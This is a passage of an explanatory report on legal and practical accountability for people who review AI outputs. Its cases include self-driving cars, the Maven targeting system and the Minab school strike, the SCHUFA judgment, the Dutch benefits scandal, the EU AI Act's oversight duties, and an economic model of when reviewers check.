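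An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, answers for the driving instead. If the car drives badly, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information. But the Act does not make the company criminally liable for dangerous driving in the user's place. It largely replaces criminal penalties for the user with regulatory penalties for the company, which has far more power to change the software.

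An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the driver was careless or that the software was defective. Benavides's family might have received compensation much sooner under such a rule.

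The 2024 Act would not have protected McGee or Vasquez, however, because both of their cars needed supervision. A driver using a Level 2 system in Britain remains fully responsible for the driving. The Act does help such drivers by making it an offence to market a car in terms likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. A British court might well have objected to some of Tesla's past advertising, including the claim in a video that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

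The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The most difficult cases will probably involve handovers. A user-in-charge may have been reading for an hour when the car signals them to take over. The Act requires the system to give them enough time to prepare, but they lose their immunity when that time runs out, even if they don't yet understand what is happening on the road. If regulators accept too short a warning, users could still end up in a moral crumple zone. They would have a better excuse than Vasquez had, because the law allowed them to stop watching.

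## Military officers who approve targets proposed by AI

Under American military policy, a human commander is in charge of every air strike, including strikes on targets proposed by software. The approving officer is the reviewer, and the armed forces are the deployer. The law of war requires both to take care, but people they injure by mistake can almost never sue them.

### How Maven proposes targets

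The Pentagon's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and intelligence databases on one map. Image-recognition models mark objects such as missile launchers, and other tools help staff rank possible targets and match each to a weapon. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

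Maven correctly recognised objects roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024 (Air Force Times). Today's models are probably much better. But many targets start as database entries that analysts wrote years ago, and better image recognition does not help if nobody compares those entries with recent pictures.

A planned strike on a fixed site normally passes through several stages. Analysts describe what the site is for, and others check their intelligence. Planners compare the site with a list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, and estimate how many civilians might die. A military lawyer advises, and then a commander approves or rejects the strike. More dangerous strikes generally need approval from a more senior commander.

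### What the approving officer must do

Directive 3000.09 is the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision. It covers weapon systems, so software that only suggests targets to people probably falls outside it.

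The law of war applies whatever software the officer uses. Commanders may attack only military objectives, must take feasible precautions to verify them, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Investigators judge officers on the information reasonably available at the time. An officer who checks a target properly but mistakenly approves a strike on a school may therefore not have broken the law.

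### What is established about the Minab strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths, counts at least 157 deaths, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156. Teachers had just begun sending pupils home because of the war, and many parents had half an hour or less to collect them.

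The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. A wall had separated the two since 2015, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Missile fragments and video point to American Tomahawks, which no other country in the war is known to operate (Just Security).

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American military operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In May 2026 he also said that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026).

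The White House said in March that the Defense Department would release a full report (Amnesty International USA). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to hold it until after the November elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to Newsweek. The government has therefore published no finding on the cause or on what part AI played.

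### What unnamed officials told the press

Officials have most consistently blamed outdated intelligence. A senators' letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) cites press reports that an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the correction did not reach the people choosing targets.

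According to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, but it is relaying an American report. If the report is accurate, this is the most serious allegation against the commanders, because ignoring a warning is worse than never receiving one.

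Bloomberg's sources also pointed to staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. They said that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Some staff, they said, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Erfan's headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything for the strike.

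Semafor's sources blamed humans instead of AI, and officials told another newspaper that the bombing was "human error" regardless of how the military had selected the target (Futurism). These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, because if staff wrongly assumed that the software checked the age of its data, their mistake was both human error and automation bias.

### Where Palantir, Anthropic and the Pentagon stand

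Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon agrees that people make the decisions. Its officials say Maven cannot select or remove targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

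Both companies can therefore say the commander is responsible, much as the developer in the Alabama heart-screening case said the doctor was. The Pentagon can say that a commander decided, but it has not said which one or on what information.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that software could have helped to catch the error, though it does not prove that the old version was defective. Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases.

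A developer may have little influence over how an army uses its model. Before the war, Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

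### Criminal trials and military discipline

The possible routes to accountability have different targets and different obstacles.

| Route | Who would answer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | Senior commanders | Someone under them must have committed a war crime |
| Criminal trial | Anyone involved in the strike | An honest mistake is rarely a crime |
| Military discipline | Anyone in the chain of command | The military decides whether to punish its own members |
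| Payments to families | The US government | Payment is voluntary |
| Suit against the state | The US government | Sovereign immunity |
| Suit against a contractor | Palantir or Anthropic | Courts usually block claims that arise from combat |

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *UN report finds “reasonable grounds” for US war crimes in missile strike* (2026).

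Some specialists doubt the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have done more to make a convincing case, and Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is also critical. One difficulty is that war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, but planners apparently aimed precise missiles at a building they believed was military. Proof that commanders had bypassed warnings would make recklessness easier to show.

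An American court martial could consider a lesser offence such as dereliction of duty, which covers negligence. The International Criminal Court would need Iran's consent or a referral from the UN Security Council, because neither Iran nor the United States is a member. Without a trial, the military can reprimand officers, remove them from command or block their promotion.

### Why families can rarely sue

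Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many negligence claims, but excludes claims arising from combat in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country. A strike in Iran falls under both exclusions. Suing the approving officer does not help, because the government normally replaces an employee who was doing their job as the defendant, and the same exclusions then apply.

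American judges are also reluctant to decide whether a military attack was justified. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory sued after American cruise missiles destroyed it. A federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question, meaning one that the elected branches of government should decide. Most other countries' courts would refuse to hear such a claim because states have immunity there too. An Iranian court might rule for the families, but they would struggle to collect the money.

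Courts have often protected private contractors as well. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Families sued the government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the targets of authorised force in wartime, even if the military picks a target by mistake. Palantir or Anthropic would probably rely on the same argument. A contractor that had hidden a known defect from the military would be in a weaker position.

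The government can still choose to pay. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Congress has also authorised the Pentagon to make condolence payments to civilians harmed by its operations. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a government that breaks the laws of war owes full reparation. But *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) says the Pentagon has been abandoning its system for responding to civilian harm, leaving victims without access to amends.

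### What happened after Kunduz

A 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which did not involve AI, shows how the American military has punished an error it admitted. On 3 October an American gunship fired on the hospital, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew had meant to hit a Taliban-held building a few hundred metres away. When their targeting system pointed to an empty field, they chose the hospital because it seemed to match the description they had.

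The charity had given its coordinates to the military days earlier, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list of protected sites. They sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Headquarters had the list, but nobody there noticed the match in time.

The military published a redacted investigation in April 2016, just under seven months after the attack. It punished 16 people, including a general.

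| Sanction | People |
|---|---|
| Suspended from command and sent out of Afghanistan | 1 |
| Letter of reprimand | 7 |
| Counselling | 6 |
| Retraining | 2 |

Nobody stood trial, because investigators concluded that the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital. The United States offered families $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. These sanctions were more than symbolic, since a reprimand can end an officer's career. But the public could not see who received which sanction, whereas the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* named all three lawyers over five false citations.

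Admitting an error does not always lead to discipline. In August 2021 an American strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The government called it a "tragic mistake" (Lawfare), but the Pentagon disciplined nobody. In the Minab case, more than nine months have passed without a published investigation or any publicly known sanction.

### Whether a human approval secures accountability

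The argument for human approval is that an officer, unlike software, can explain a decision to investigators and face consequences if it was a bad one. But this accountability makes strikes safer only if the officer can detect the AI's errors and expects consequences for missing them.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If officers had approved them all that day, the time available for each would have depended on how many officers shared the work.

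| Officers approving targets round the clock | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |

An officer with a minute and a half to review a target can read a summary and confirm that staff have ticked the required boxes, while one with half an hour could ask for a recent satellite image and compare it with the file. In Minab, this check would probably have revealed a playground. The Pentagon has not published how many officers approved the first day's targets or how long they spent.

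Defenders of the process can reply that approval is only the last stage. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's fixed targets long before, so the pace of the strikes does not show how quickly anyone approved them. A commander can also reasonably rely on analysts and lawyers, as a surgeon relies on a laboratory. This is a good reply, though Bloomberg's sources said staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts.

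Earlier stages help most when they are independent. If three stages each caught 80% of wrong targets independently, 0.8% of wrong targets would get through all three. But if all three relied on the same outdated database entry, they could all fail to recognize the same school. A civilian-harm team that looked for signs of ordinary life around a target might have provided a separate check, but Central Command's team reportedly had one person left.

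The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. At that scale, even an error rate of one in 1,000 would have meant about 13 mistaken strikes.

Investigators apply a legal standard of what an officer could reasonably have known, so an officer with less time to check is harder to blame. Much of the responsibility then belongs to whoever set the pace, cut the civilian-harm staff or left the databases unconnected, though none of them had to sign the approval. Unless the approving officer ignored a clear warning, punishing only that officer may put them in a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for a failure they had little control over.

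Congress can question the people who made those wider decisions. In a letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after the warning. A bipartisan group of senators has also tried to freeze 75% of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over the investigations, according to Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report*. The freeze would be a mild penalty, but it would fall on someone with the power to change the process.

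Software could also make the check quicker. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want it to compare each target automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If the system recorded each warning and the name of anyone who overrode it, investigators could establish what the approving officer knew.

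## European and English law on human review of automated decisions

People in the EU have extra rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. European law therefore has to be more precise than the Pentagon's weapons policy, which requires "appropriate" human judgment without saying how much. Courts and regulators have to work out whether a human check is real or a formality.

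### Article 22 and token reviewers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with that person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

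The word "solely" could let organisations avoid the rule by paying someone to approve whatever the software decides. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the staff knew or were qualified to judge. The burden of proof matters a great deal here. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. The employer can prove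 it much more easily because it has the records.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A bank employee can have full authority over a loan and still follow the applicant's credit score nearly every time. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

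A lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The CJEU rejected that defence. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 applies to the agency. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get a proper explanation of the refusal. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

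SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, as the National Law Review explains.

The judgment puts responsibility on the company that understands the score. Hamburg's data protection regulator soon noted that AI systems often prepare decisions in a similar way, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. But SCHUFA calculated the scores itself. If a developer instead sells software and never handles the applicants' data, the GDPR's duties fall mainly on the deployer.

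The CJEU did not say how often a bank must depart from scores to show that it does not draw strongly on them. A bank that follows 98% of low scores may be rubber-stamping them, or the scores may be accurate. It would be more useful to know what else the bank's employees looked at, and whether strong evidence in an applicant's favour ever changed the result.

EDRi (2026), a European digital-rights group, objected that a European Commission proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that by spring 2026, a draft the member states were discussing no longer contained the change.

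Britain has already loosened its own version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows automated decisions more widely, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People can still contest a decision and ask for human intervention. Under the Act, a decision is automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so British courts will also have to decide when a reviewer's involvement is meaningful.

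### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials did not learn why the model had given an application a high score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

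The tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of families as fraudsters. It often made parents repay a whole year's benefits or more over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some lost their homes. The model was only one cause. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and the highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until 2019.

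An official who knew the reasons for a score could have questioned them. But even a careful official who followed the rules could have missed the discrimination, because the model affected whom the office checked. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 families, 5% have made a small paperwork mistake, and that the model sends 40% of one group and 10% of the other for review.

| | Non-citizens | Citizens |
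|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Families with a mistake | 50 | 50 |
| Share that officials check | 40% | 10% |
| Families that lose their benefits | 20 | 5 |

Every family that loses its benefits has made a mistake, so each file looks correct on its own. Only someone who compares the groups can see the unfairness. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reviewing single outputs and also monitoring results across many cases, which it calls "systemic" oversight.

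The consequences fell mostly on institutions. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on nationality, which moved money from one part of the state to another. The government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and taxpayers funded this too. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case.

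Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election was due. Rutte won the election and remained prime minister, so the resignation was a less severe sanction than it sounds. The junior minister responsible for benefits had resigned in 2019, and two other senior politicians left politics over the scandal. None of these politicians had reviewed the applications. The officials who checked them seem to have largely escaped public blame, so this was not a typical moral crumple zone.

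### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including a duty of human oversight. These systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and those in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. The Act excludes military AI, Annex III does not cover a lawyer's chatbot or a consultant's drafting tool, and most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars. The oversight duty would therefore cover only a minority of the AI systems in this report's earlier cases.

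Article 14 applies to the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
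- stop the system safely

Article 14's strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, borders and asylum. It is important that the two checks are separate, as the three lawyers' failure in *Johnson v. Dunn* showed.

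Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions and choose reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months (summarised in INNOQ's *Article 26*). The article sets no minimum time for a review, though a court could decide that "support" includes enough time to do the job.

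The Act puts these duties on organisations. An employee who reviews the output has no duty of their own under Article 14 or 26, but their employer can break the law by assigning the review to someone untrained. A self-employed doctor who used a high-risk system would be both deployer and reviewer. Companies can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its public authorities, so a government could exempt an office like the Dutch one from fines.

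### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for regulated products, but the standards on how to comply were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates without changing Articles 14 and 26.

| High-risk system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
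| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in their design |

An "older" system is one that was on the market or in use before the relevant start date. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can therefore avoid Articles 14 and 26 as long as the system's design stays much the same. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to the system's decisions.

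The amendments also weakened a general duty on training. Developers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### How a victim gets compensation

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives victims no claim for damages. The Society for Computers and Law's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the Act does not address liability between private parties.

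In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, once a victim had proved that a company was at fault, the court would have presumed that the fault led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

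That loss matters less for reviewed decisions. According to the proposal's preamble, the directive did not need to cover harm that followed from a human assessment if the AI had only supplied information or advice, because a victim could trace such harm to a human in the ordinary way. A deployer might therefore have avoided the new rules by giving the final decision to a reviewer.

The new Product Liability Directive has become law and covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if the developer refuses or if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A victim's lawyer could argue that Article 14 of the AI Act is such a requirement.

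### Tracing one error through the claims

Suppose an Irish hospital starts using new triage software in 2028. Ireland is a useful example because EU law applies there and its negligence law is much like England's. A man arrives with chest pain, and the software ranks him as low priority. A nurse approves the ranking in four seconds. He waits three hours, has a heart attack and suffers permanent damage valued at €300,000.

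| Defendant | Claim | Must he prove fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse (reviewer) | Negligence | Yes, the nurse's |
| Hospital (deployer) | Vicarious liability | Yes, the nurse's |
| Hospital | Negligence in organising the review | Yes, the hospital's |
| Hospital | Compensation under the GDPR | No, but he must prove a breach, and the hospital can try to prove it was not at fault |
| Developer | Negligence | Yes, the developer's |
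| Developer | Product liability | No, but he must prove a defect |

He must also prove causation, so all six claims fail if he would have had the same heart attack after prompt treatment.

The first two claims depend on whether a careful nurse would have overruled the software, and a careful nurse might not have if the patient's symptoms looked mild. The third may be stronger if the hospital gave one nurse 60 patients to check in an hour. For the GDPR claim, he could argue that a four-second approval was a token check, so the software had in effect made the decision alone.

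Product liability looks most promising, but he must show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. One wrong ranking does not prove this, since no triage system is perfect. The developer would probably reply that it instructed nurses to check every ranking, which could help it argue that the software was safe when used properly. A court might answer that a developer should expect nurses to be busy.

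If he does prove a defect, the directive makes the developer, as the manufacturer, fully liable to him even if the nurse's mistake contributed to the harm. He could therefore collect the whole €300,000 from the developer, which could then try to recover part of it from the hospital. Under the Florida jury's division of fault in the Benavides case, he would have received only 33%, or €99,000, from the developer.

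Product liability does not help people who lose only money. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property or personal data, but not a wrongly refused loan or a lost benefit. A Dutch parent who lost a benefit would need to rely on the GDPR, public law or proof of fault.

### How English law compares

England has a special regime for self-driving cars but no general counterpart to Articles 14 and 26. Most questions about reviewers fall under the law of negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms explains how that law would probably apply. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the Taskforce (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026).

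The Taskforce thinks English law can already resolve most disputes over AI, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. An English patient with the same injury could bring similar negligence claims, but a product liability claim would be harder because Britain's current law was written for physical goods.

According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Taskforce also considers whether a later event breaks the chain of causation. A developer or deployer could be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless that harm was unforeseeable. The company would probably not be liable if a criminal misused the system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. A reviewer who misses an error is quite different from a criminal, and a developer who could foresee that busy reviewers would miss errors would struggle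 to argue that the reviewer's mistake broke the chain.

Reviewing an AI system's output can create liability for some kinds of claim. Slaughter and May report the Taskforce's view that a person could be liable for defamation if they reviewed an AI system's false statement before it was published. Deceit requires a company to know that a statement is false or to be reckless about its truth, which is easier to prove if an employee has read it. A company might therefore prefer to avoid human review, but the Taskforce's view is that this would not fully protect it. A business that uses AI to publish statements could still be liable for defamation without any human review, and a court could find it negligent for poor design or testing.

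The Taskforce takes the view that failing to use AI can be negligent. Professionals could also be negligent for using an unsuitable model or not checking its output. The standard of care will probably rise as tools improve and more people adopt them. A higher standard should benefit patients and clients if the tools are accurate, but professionals may struggle to tell when a tool has gone from optional to expected.

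Following common practice may not be a complete defence, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026), because a court can find the practice itself careless. A court could find that a triage nurse who approved rankings in four seconds was careless, even if every other triage nurse did the same.

Simmons & Simmons also describe *Cork v Smith*, a recent High Court case in which lawyers relied on an insolvency rule that an AI system had invented. The tool displayed warnings, but the lawyers did not check the rule properly, then used AI again to try to justify the mistake. Their supervisors did not know that anyone was using AI. The judge said that lawyers "bear ultimate responsibility for their work", much as American judges have.

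English law can adapt without new legislation, but it does so only when somebody can afford to sue and refuses to settle.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found two faults. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking these policies require, yet the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed or controversial system. An agency can promise that a person will catch the system's errors, and the agency and its supplier can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

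Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan democratically before the agency could go ahead. This would be slow, and voters may not be good judges of an error rate. But the agency would at least have to show that its reviewers can catch mistakes.

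Gaube and colleagues share some of his concern, warning that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They still think oversight can work, and would judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The AI Act also requires oversight to be "effective", but it does not require anyone to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

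### Automation bias as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it will work well as written. The developer has the explicit duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls the workload, training and working conditions that help to cause it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as also obliging deployers to act. This reading is plausible, but the article does not explicitly require it.

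A developer might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, but a nurse with 60 rankings to approve may know about automation bias and still have no time to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law should require measures that reduce the bias. They also warn that reviewers who learn to distrust the software may reject correct advice, which can harm people too.

It is hard to prove that the bias affected a particular decision. One mistaken approval could have many causes, so an expert would want to see a pattern across many decisions. Knowing the right answer also helps, but people sometimes disagree about what it is. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the developer's 80% threshold for fairness. A reviewer might still consider the result fair, and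 a court applying discrimination law might use neither standard.

They also point out that a developer can sometimes classify its own system as not high-risk because it only supports a human assessment. Article 14 then does not apply, even though people may rely too heavily on the system's suggestions. This loophole does not cover Annex III systems that profile individuals, which always count as high-risk.

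A deployer that meets the AI Act's oversight duties can still break the GDPR. If a trained reviewer who knows about automation bias nearly always follows the software, a court applying SCHUFA could find that the software made the decision.

### Evidence and someone to sue

The best defence of these duties is that they are useful even if reviewers miss many errors. A named organisation must choose and train the reviewer and keep records, and a regulator can fine it if it does not. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. Reporters used similar records to show that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. Without such records, the man in the Irish example might never learn that the nurse took four seconds.

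This defence addresses Green's worry about blame better than his worry about errors. Good records can show that a hospital gave its nurse an impossible job, which makes it harder to blame the nurse alone. But they help the nurse catch the next mistake only if the hospital changes the job for fear of a fine or lawsuit.

The records also have to exist. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart shows who was supposed to review decisions, but not whether they had the time or authority to disagree.

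Even good logs may no longer exist when someone brings a claim. The AI Act requires deployers to keep them for at least six months unless another law sets a different period, but injury claims often start a year or more after the event. If a patient spends eight months recovering before seeing a lawyer, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the record of the nurse's review.

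## Whether accountability makes reviewers catch more errors

A record of who approved an error helps a court decide whom to blame, but it makes future errors less likely only if the prospect of blame changes how reviewers work and those changes help them catch more errors. Economists have worked out when a self-interested reviewer would check, and psychologists have tested what people do when money or reputation is at stake.

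### When checking pays for the reviewer

Imagine a reviewer who cares only about the cost of checking and the risk of a sanction. Checking an item is worth it when

cost of checking < P(error) × catch rate × P(sanction if missed) × size of sanction

P(error) is the chance that the AI system got this item wrong. The catch rate matters because a check that misses the error doesn't help the reviewer.

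Suppose a check takes ten minutes of a professional's time and costs $25. The AI is wrong 2% of the time, the check always finds the error, and a missed error leads to a sanction 30% of the time. Each check then has a 0.6% chance of preventing a sanction, so checking saves the professional money on average only if the sanction exceeds $25 ÷ 0.006, or about $4,170. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, the sanction has to exceed about $41,700. If the check catches only half of the errors, both thresholds double.

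The median sum in the American court decisions on lawyers' invented citations was $3,000, which would be too little to justify the check even at the 2% error rate. But the lawyer also risks embarrassment, losing clients and losing their licence. Many reviewers also check because they would hate to harm someone.

Even so, people seem to weigh the effort of checking and the stakes roughly as the condition implies. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or confident in the system. One had stopped checking closely without noticing, and began to verify things again only after finding a reference the AI had invented.

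### How a better AI can leave more errors in place

As the AI improves, each check is less likely to save the reviewer from a sanction. The next table covers 10,000 items and assumes a $10,000 sanction, a 90% catch rate, and the same $25 cost and 30% chance as before.

| AI error rate | Expected saving per check | Does the reviewer check? | Errors before review | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
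| 2% | $54.00 | Yes | 200 | 20 |
| 1% | $27.00 | Yes | 100 | 10 |
| 0.8% | $21.60 | No | 80 | 80 |
| 0.2% | $5.40 | No | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1% | $2.70 | No | 10 | 10 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, it makes a fifth fewer errors, but eight times as many get past the reviewers. The error rate then has to fall to 0.1% before the people affected are as safe as they were at 1%.

The reviewer may still be right to stop. At an error rate of 0.8%, checking all 10,000 items costs $250,000 and catches 72 errors, or about $3,470 for each. That is far too much to spend on catching a wrong postcode, but very little to spend on catching a fatal drug dose. But the reviewer compares the $3,470 with an expected sanction of $3,000, however much harm the error would do. The reviewer's choice reliably matches the public interest only if the expected sanction is about as large as the harm.

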